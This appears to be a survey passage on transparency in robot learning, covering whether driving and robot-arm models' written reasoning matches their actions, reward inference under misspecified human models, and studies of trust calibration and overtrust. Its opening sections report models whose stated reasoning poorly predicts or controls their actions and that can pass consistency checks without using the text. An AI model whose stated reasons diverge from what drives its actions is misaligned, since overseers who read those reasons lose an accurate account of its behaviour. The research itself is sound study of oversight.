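Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that agreement in four driving models. They deleted each model's reasoning or rewrote it with a wrong decision, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. Separately, they checked whether the models' unedited paths ended on the side that their reasoning named. These are the results for three of the models on the same set of driving events:

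| Model | Change when text was deleted | Change when the decision was wrong | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually predicted which way the car would go, but deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. A person could read the text to anticipate the car's path, but would have less success correcting the path by editing the text. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to edits, but the direction it stated predicted its path no better than chance.

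Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car can nudge left on a road that curves right, but that doesn't easily explain why the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 cm apart. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak partly because even the largest effect of changing the text's meaning, 0.64 m, was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and that text edit moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 m, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

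The researchers also removed objects from the camera images, such as a truck that appeared in the model's text as the reason for moving over. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new text. The researchers did not report how often this happened.

In driving, Karnik and colleagues had found that correcting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning reduced collisions in difficult scenarios. When they analyzed the model's behavior, they looked at braking, whereas Manalu and colleagues checked left and right steering. The model's text may therefore be a better guide to its speed than to its steering.

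The robot-arm model that Karnik and colleagues tested showed little connection between its written reasoning and its actions. Over 100 simulated attempts, it succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning, none significantly different from the 86% with its own text. When its text included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as planned 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and did not detectably move 76% of the time. The lack of movement may often be harmless, because the arm may still be on its way to the object, but that explanation fits the opposite movements less well.

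Trinh and colleagues found a much stronger connection in the same model. Naming the wrong object in its reasoning lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points, even though its instruction was correct. They used tasks in which only the words determine the goal, while the benchmark used by Karnik and colleagues also includes tasks in which the scene makes much of the goal clear. The text may therefore matter most when the robot has no other way to know what to do. If so, testing written reasoning on one kind of task does not show that a teacher can trust it on another.

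Training can make the text and motion more consistent. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to check five links in a driving model's reasoning, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated reason, then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. In German driving scenes it had not trained on, all five links were consistent 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a version trained only to match expert paths. The rewarded model's average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m.

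Rare hazards remained difficult. The researchers edited 66 scenes to add dangers such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The new model gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. An AI model judged both these results and the consistency of the text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check without using the text to compute its actions.

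### When the robot misjudges the teacher

Even a robot whose objective is easy to describe needs a model of the person, both to choose what to show and to interpret the response. A single mistake in this model can make the robot do both badly. Suppose the coffee robot has learned to pass 20 cm from the laptop, and its teacher wants 25 cm. The robot assumes that people can see a 5 cm difference, so it shows one path and waits for a correction. The teacher can't see the difference and does nothing. The robot interprets this as approval and becomes more confident in the wrong distance.

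Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors affect the rewards that robots infer. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behavior can differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error in the reward's weights can exceed half its maximum.

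The proof constructs a person whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions in the robot's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The second result limits the error under a more natural condition:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average difference between how the person acts and how the robot expects them to act, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number c is larger when people's choices depend more sharply on their weights. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving D halves this limit.

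The condition is roughly that once increasing a weight has made an action less attractive, increasing it further does not make the action more attractive again. For example, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. But in simulations with several human biases, and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

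This means that a robot learning from demonstrations should learn a better objective if it has a better model of people. However, the limit applies only to the weights, and a small error in a weight can have large consequences for behavior in a new environment. The result also does not cover how a robot chooses what to show people. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, the robot made worse choices when it assumed that people make exact inferences.

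### Making complex objectives easier to correct

Learned abstractions are the best tested of the possible remedies. The surveys by Sanneman and colleagues show that less distorted abstractions help people rank features and that simpler ones take less effort, but not that people then give a robot better corrections. The exact method also slows down as the number of situations grows, so a real robot would need an approximate version.

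Another approach is to teach the robot the right features before it learns how much each one matters. The coffee robot's teacher could move the arm from directly above the laptop to a point well away from it, and the robot could learn a measure that changes steadily along the way. The teacher would then give demonstrations or corrections as usual. In experiments, dividing the lesson this way reduced the amount of data the robot needed, and the learned reward worked better in new situations than a neural reward learned all at once. These gains were in the robot's learning rather than the teacher's ability to find mistakes, although the approach also gives the robot and teacher a shared feature to discuss. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structured features always require more effort from people.

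The robot can also explain just one decision. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses reward decomposition, the method behind the reward bars in the strategy game study by Anderson and colleagues. The coffee robot might explain its choice of route like this:

| Route | Time | Risk of spilling | Laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
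| Past the laptop | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Around the laptop | −4 | −1 | 0 | −5 |

The teacher can see the mistake from the zeros without understanding how the robot would behave anywhere else. But an objective with 20 features would need 20 columns. Leaving out every feature that has the same value for both routes would shorten the table, but it would also remove the laptop. The robot would do better to let the teacher ask about the laptop by name.

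Such explanations may also not be enough on their own. In the strategy game study, only people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars had a significantly better mental model of the agent than people who saw no explanation. The 2022 paper proposes combining explanations of single decisions with chosen examples of behavior, which could also show people how the robot acts in other situations.

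## Whether transparency calibrates trust or inflates it

A teacher cannot check every part of a complex objective, so they have to decide when to leave the robot alone and when to watch it. Transparency should make that decision easier, but a display can also make people trust a robot more without helping them tell when it is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a feeling or belief about a robot, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behavior, such as following a robot's advice or letting it finish a task without taking control. Someone may rate a robot as trustworthy and still check everything it does, or distrust it and rely on it anyway because they are busy.

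Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a robot and how reliable the robot is. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) describes two kinds of mismatch, overtrust and undertrust. A teacher who overtrusts the coffee robot leaves the room while it carries a cup past the laptop, while one who undertrusts it keeps watching it when it needs no help.

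Suppose a robot succeeds at 9 of 10 easy tasks and 4 of 10 hard ones. A person lets it do 75% of the easy tasks and 55% of the hard ones. One display makes the robot seem more capable in general, while another shows which tasks it finds hard:

| | Reliance on easy tasks | Reliance on hard tasks | Average reliance | Average gap from success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 75% | 55% | 65% | 15 points |
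| Robot seems more capable | 95% | 75% | 85% | 20 points |
| Display shows which tasks are hard | 90% | 40% | 65% | 0 points |

Over ten easy and ten hard tasks, the person without a display can expect 4.05 failures. The display that makes the robot seem more capable raises this to 5.45. The display that shows which tasks are hard lowers it to 3.3, even though the robot still does 13 of the 20 tasks. A questionnaire about trust in general might show more trust with the harmful display and no change with the useful one.

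Matching the rates is a crude test. If the robot can do four of the ten hard tasks, someone who lets it do four has the right rate, even if those are four it fails at. A stricter test is to count how often people accept the robot's right actions and how often they accept its wrong ones.

Some studies measure only ratings. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that, for all three kinds of explanation compared, people who were more satisfied with an assistive robot's explanations also trusted the robot more. That correlation does not show whether the robot deserved the trust.

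### Critical states

Transparency can improve calibration if people see how a robot behaves when mistakes are costly. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people a robot's critical states, the situations in which it considers the choice of action especially important. They measured this with the robot's Q-values:

criticality(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

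A state is critical if the result exceeds a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS, the method for choosing clips of Pac-Man, subtracts the value of the worst action instead of the average. The difference matters when a self-driving car has four ways to steer:

| Situation | Expected reward of each action | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 20, 19, 19, 18 | 1 | 2 |
| One action causes a crash | 20, 20, 20, −40 | 15 | 60 |
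| Only one action avoids a crash | 20, −40, −40, −40 | 45 | 60 |

Subtracting the worst value makes the last two situations look equally important. Subtracting the average ranks the last one much higher, because a car that does not take exactly the right action there will probably crash.

If a robot has no Q-values, the software can instead look for states where its choice of action is least random. This works only if training has encouraged the robot to act randomly wherever the choice matters little. Otherwise, the robot may strongly favor one action in each state, and every state will look critical.

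Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car along a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, the better one once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people learned about both policies by seeing ten critical states from each, random states, or a one-minute rollout. To keep the critical states varied, the software sorted the most critical 10% of 10,000 time steps into ten groups and showed the most critical state from each group.

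People then rated how likely they would be to take control in seven situations where the right action mattered. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = .001). In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control overall, so the display made them rely on both policies more while helping them tell the two apart.

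The trust ratings barely registered this. People who had seen critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, but not significantly.

The participants said what they would do but never had to take the wheel. A driver needs to know both that a policy is worse and which situations it cannot handle, but the main analysis combined all seven situations. It shows that people relied less on the worse policy, but not that they would take over in those situations.

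### Explanations from a faulty robot

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) varied both a robot's reliability and its explanations. The 140 people in the analysis each worked with one of six simulated robots on three missions to search a town. The robot said whether each building was safe before the person entered. The person could put on protective gear, which took time, or go in without it. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear had to restart the mission.

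Some of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so they called dangerous buildings safe. A robot gave only its recommendation, added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or described what each sensor had detected. These are the results for the faulty robot:

| What the robot gave | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
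|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Recommendation and observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

With either explanation, people working with the faulty robot made significantly more correct decisions, while the share of recommendations they followed did not change significantly. The trust ratings alone look like inflation, because these people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as people trusted the perfect robot that explained nothing, which scored 6.39 for trust.

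The averages allow an estimate of how often people followed right and wrong recommendations. In this scenario, about one in six recommendations was wrong. If that rate was the same in every group, people who received no explanation followed 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the robot's confidence followed 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. By the stricter test, the second group's reliance was much better calibrated.

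The explanations helped because they were different when the robot was likely to be wrong. The robot's confidence fell when its faulty camera conflicted with its other sensors, which still worked. Someone reading the observations could also see that the camera had detected no gunmen but the microphone had picked up unfriendly voices. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the robot more because these clues made it more useful. If so, at least some of the extra trust was justified.

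A confidence figure still does little to help people correct a robot. People who saw one felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although it contained no information about the sensors. They could decide when to put on gear but had no way to know that the camera needed repair.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a similar result for people managing uninhabited vehicles, who had to decide whether to agree with automated advice that was sometimes wrong. When the system was more transparent, they decided more accurately and faster, and they also trusted it more. Higher trust and better calibration can therefore occur together.

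### Following a robot that has already failed

Other experiments show how easily people can rely on a robot they have reason to distrust. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study in which a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

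*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had just seen it perform poorly. In later trials, people questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

The participants who followed the faulty robot may not all have trusted it with their lives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Because the robot gave no reasons for its directions, the study shows how much people may rely on a faulty robot without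 transparency, but not whether transparency would make them rely on it more.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested what a robot's reasons add. In their simulation, a robot took people to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. About 60 people saw each message:

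| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages significantly increased the rate of following compared with no message. "Because I am a robot" is an explanation in form only, and the apparent increase from 12% to 25% could have been due to chance. The no-message group came from an earlier experiment, so it may have differed in other ways.

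The most persuasive reason was untrue, because the two exits were equally far away. The crowd's exit was out of sight, so people could not easily compare the distances. The experiment shows that an unsupported reason can persuade people, but not that it led them into harm, since the robot's exit was no farther away. A longer message describing the robot's training and camera persuaded no more people than the short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

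### Comparing types of explanation

If any explanation could inflate trust, people should trust an adviser that gives reasons more than one that does not. At Georgia Tech, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found no such effect. They had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and behavior. An on-screen agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each one. In the main part of the study it was right nine times and wrong five. People received no explanation or one of seven kinds, which they rated on a 30-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 210:

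| Explanation | Rating of the explanation | Trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for the next likeliest answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| A table of how relevant each feature was | 167 | 61.8 |
| The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A flow chart of the decision | 164 | 61.0 |
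| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| The probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated the table of probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. They preferred similar information in a sentence about experts, so the format was probably part of the problem. People who received no explanation gave a higher average rating than those who saw probabilities, which suggests that the questionnaire also measured a general impression of the agent.

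The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust, accuracy, or how often people accepted right or wrong advice. People who rated the explanations higher tended to trust the agent more (ρ = 0.56), but this was only weakly related to answering correctly (ρ = 0.15). Someone who likes an adviser may rate it as both clear and trustworthy without using its advice any better.

This result counts against the idea that explanations automatically inflate reliance, but it is also discouraging for calibration. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, including ones that supported the agent's wrong answers. They also told people that a different agent answered each question, so nobody could learn when a particular agent tended to fail.

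Meta-analyses suggest that the average effect is modest. Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Most of those studies measured trust with surveys. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) pooled data from 7,706 participants to compare AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The ten studies in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* were not enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

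An explanation can improve people's performance without improving the calibration of their trust. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time about questions with two possible answers, and an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often. They gain 7 points of accuracy from the right advice and lose 3 from the wrong advice, so their accuracy rises by 4 points even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. To detect this, researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

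### A display of what the robot thinks the person wants

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied transparency when a person and a robot control an arm together. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it:

movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's action

The number α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. If the robot is confident but wrong, the person has to fight it and may not know why.

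Twenty-five people used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling on a more cluttered table. The robot guessed which object the person wanted, and either did not reveal its guess or revealed it in one of four ways. A sparse visual display drew a box around the guessed object. A rich one drew a box around every object and showed the robot's confidence in each. The other two were sparse and rich spoken versions.

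All four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the person's goal more of the time. They also reduced how often the robot changed its guess, which the researchers used as a measure of corrections. People benefited from seeing or hearing the guess but apparently did not need the probabilities behind it, since none of the four was significantly better than the others.

The trust results were less consistent. In the sorting task, where it was harder to tell which object the robot had in mind, the sparse visual display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 (p = .033 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other feedback significantly raised trust in either task. However, average trust rose almost as much with the sparse display in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, so the study does not establish that the display affects trust more when a task is ambiguous.

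The study also measured trust rather than calibration. People rated their trust after using each version, but the researchers did not vary the reliability of the robot's guesses between trials and check whether trust followed. The increase in trust could still have been justified, because the robot guessed correctly more of the time when people could see its guess and adjust the joystick as soon as it was wrong. A better test would secretly make the guesses worse for some objects and measure whether people took more control when reaching for those.

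### Trust that comes from agreeing about goals

People may also trust a robot more because it wants what they want, even if it reveals nothing new about itself. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a robot advised people searching a town for threats. At each site, they could send in an armored vehicle first, which took time, or go in without it and risk losing health. The robot weighed the two costs:

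reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a threat, a person would lose 10 units of health by meeting it unprotected, and using a protective vehicle takes 10 units of time. A person who weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3 expects to lose 4.2 points without the vehicle and 3 with it, so they want to use it. A robot that weights both at 0.5 calculates an expected loss of 3 points without the vehicle and 5 with it, so it advises against using it. The person sees this as bad advice, even though the robot calculated correctly from its own weights.

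Twenty-four students each completed three missions of 40 sites. In one mission, the robot used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the person's weights from their choices and then adopted them. In the other two, it kept its own weights. The interface showed the threat level and the robot's recommendation, but not the weights.

When the robot adopted people's weights, their average trust was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 in the other missions. They also followed about 36 of its 40 recommendations, instead of 28 or 29, and reported a lower workload. But the team did not perform significantly better. Bhat and colleagues think people had enough information to make much the same choices in every mission, and that the adaptive robot mostly recommended what they would have done anyway.

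In the researchers' simulations, trust stayed high when threats were rare, even if the robot's priorities differed from the person's, and the mismatch damaged trust mainly when threats were common. A teacher might similarly trust the coffee robot for weeks while the laptop is out of the way.

Agreement can also lead people to trust a robot that shares their mistakes. Bhat and colleagues caution that a robot should not always copy a person's priorities, especially if the person is extremely averse to risk. When a robot is learning a task, though, the standard for success is the teacher's intended objective. A coffee robot that passes close to the laptop every time may be reliably meeting its own objective while failing the teacher's, and a display that reveals this should lower trust in the robot.

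### Exposing weaknesses and checking them

A confidence figure helped in one study and not in another, largely because of what people saw when the robot was wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the faulty scout's confidence figure fell when its sensors disagreed, so people had a reason to reject some of its advice. In the study by Silva and colleagues, every explanation supported the agent's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The same problem can arise when a robot's written reasons do not match what drives its motion.

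People also have to recognize a weakness when they see it. Before the driving study, Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using made-up sets of critical states, some with a deliberate error. People trusted the policy much less when a set showed it moving its paddle the wrong way, but their ratings did not fall significantly when a set left out a state that should have been critical. If the coffee robot gave the laptop no weight, its critical states and HIGHLIGHTS clips would leave out such states too.

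Finally, people need a way to check what the robot tells them. The joystick users knew which object they wanted, so they could immediately tell whether the robot had guessed correctly, but the people in the simulated emergency had little way to check which exit was closer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not calibrate trust, citing an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content. It recommends making people actively verify advice, for example by asking them, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

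Reminding people to check may not be enough. In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, some people were told to take their time and examine the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate, but this feedback did not make their decisions more accurate. The coffee robot's teacher could do a more specific check by marking how close to the laptop an acceptable path could come before seeing the robot's plan. If the plan crossed that mark, the teacher would have a reason to correct the robot, however trustworthy it seemed.
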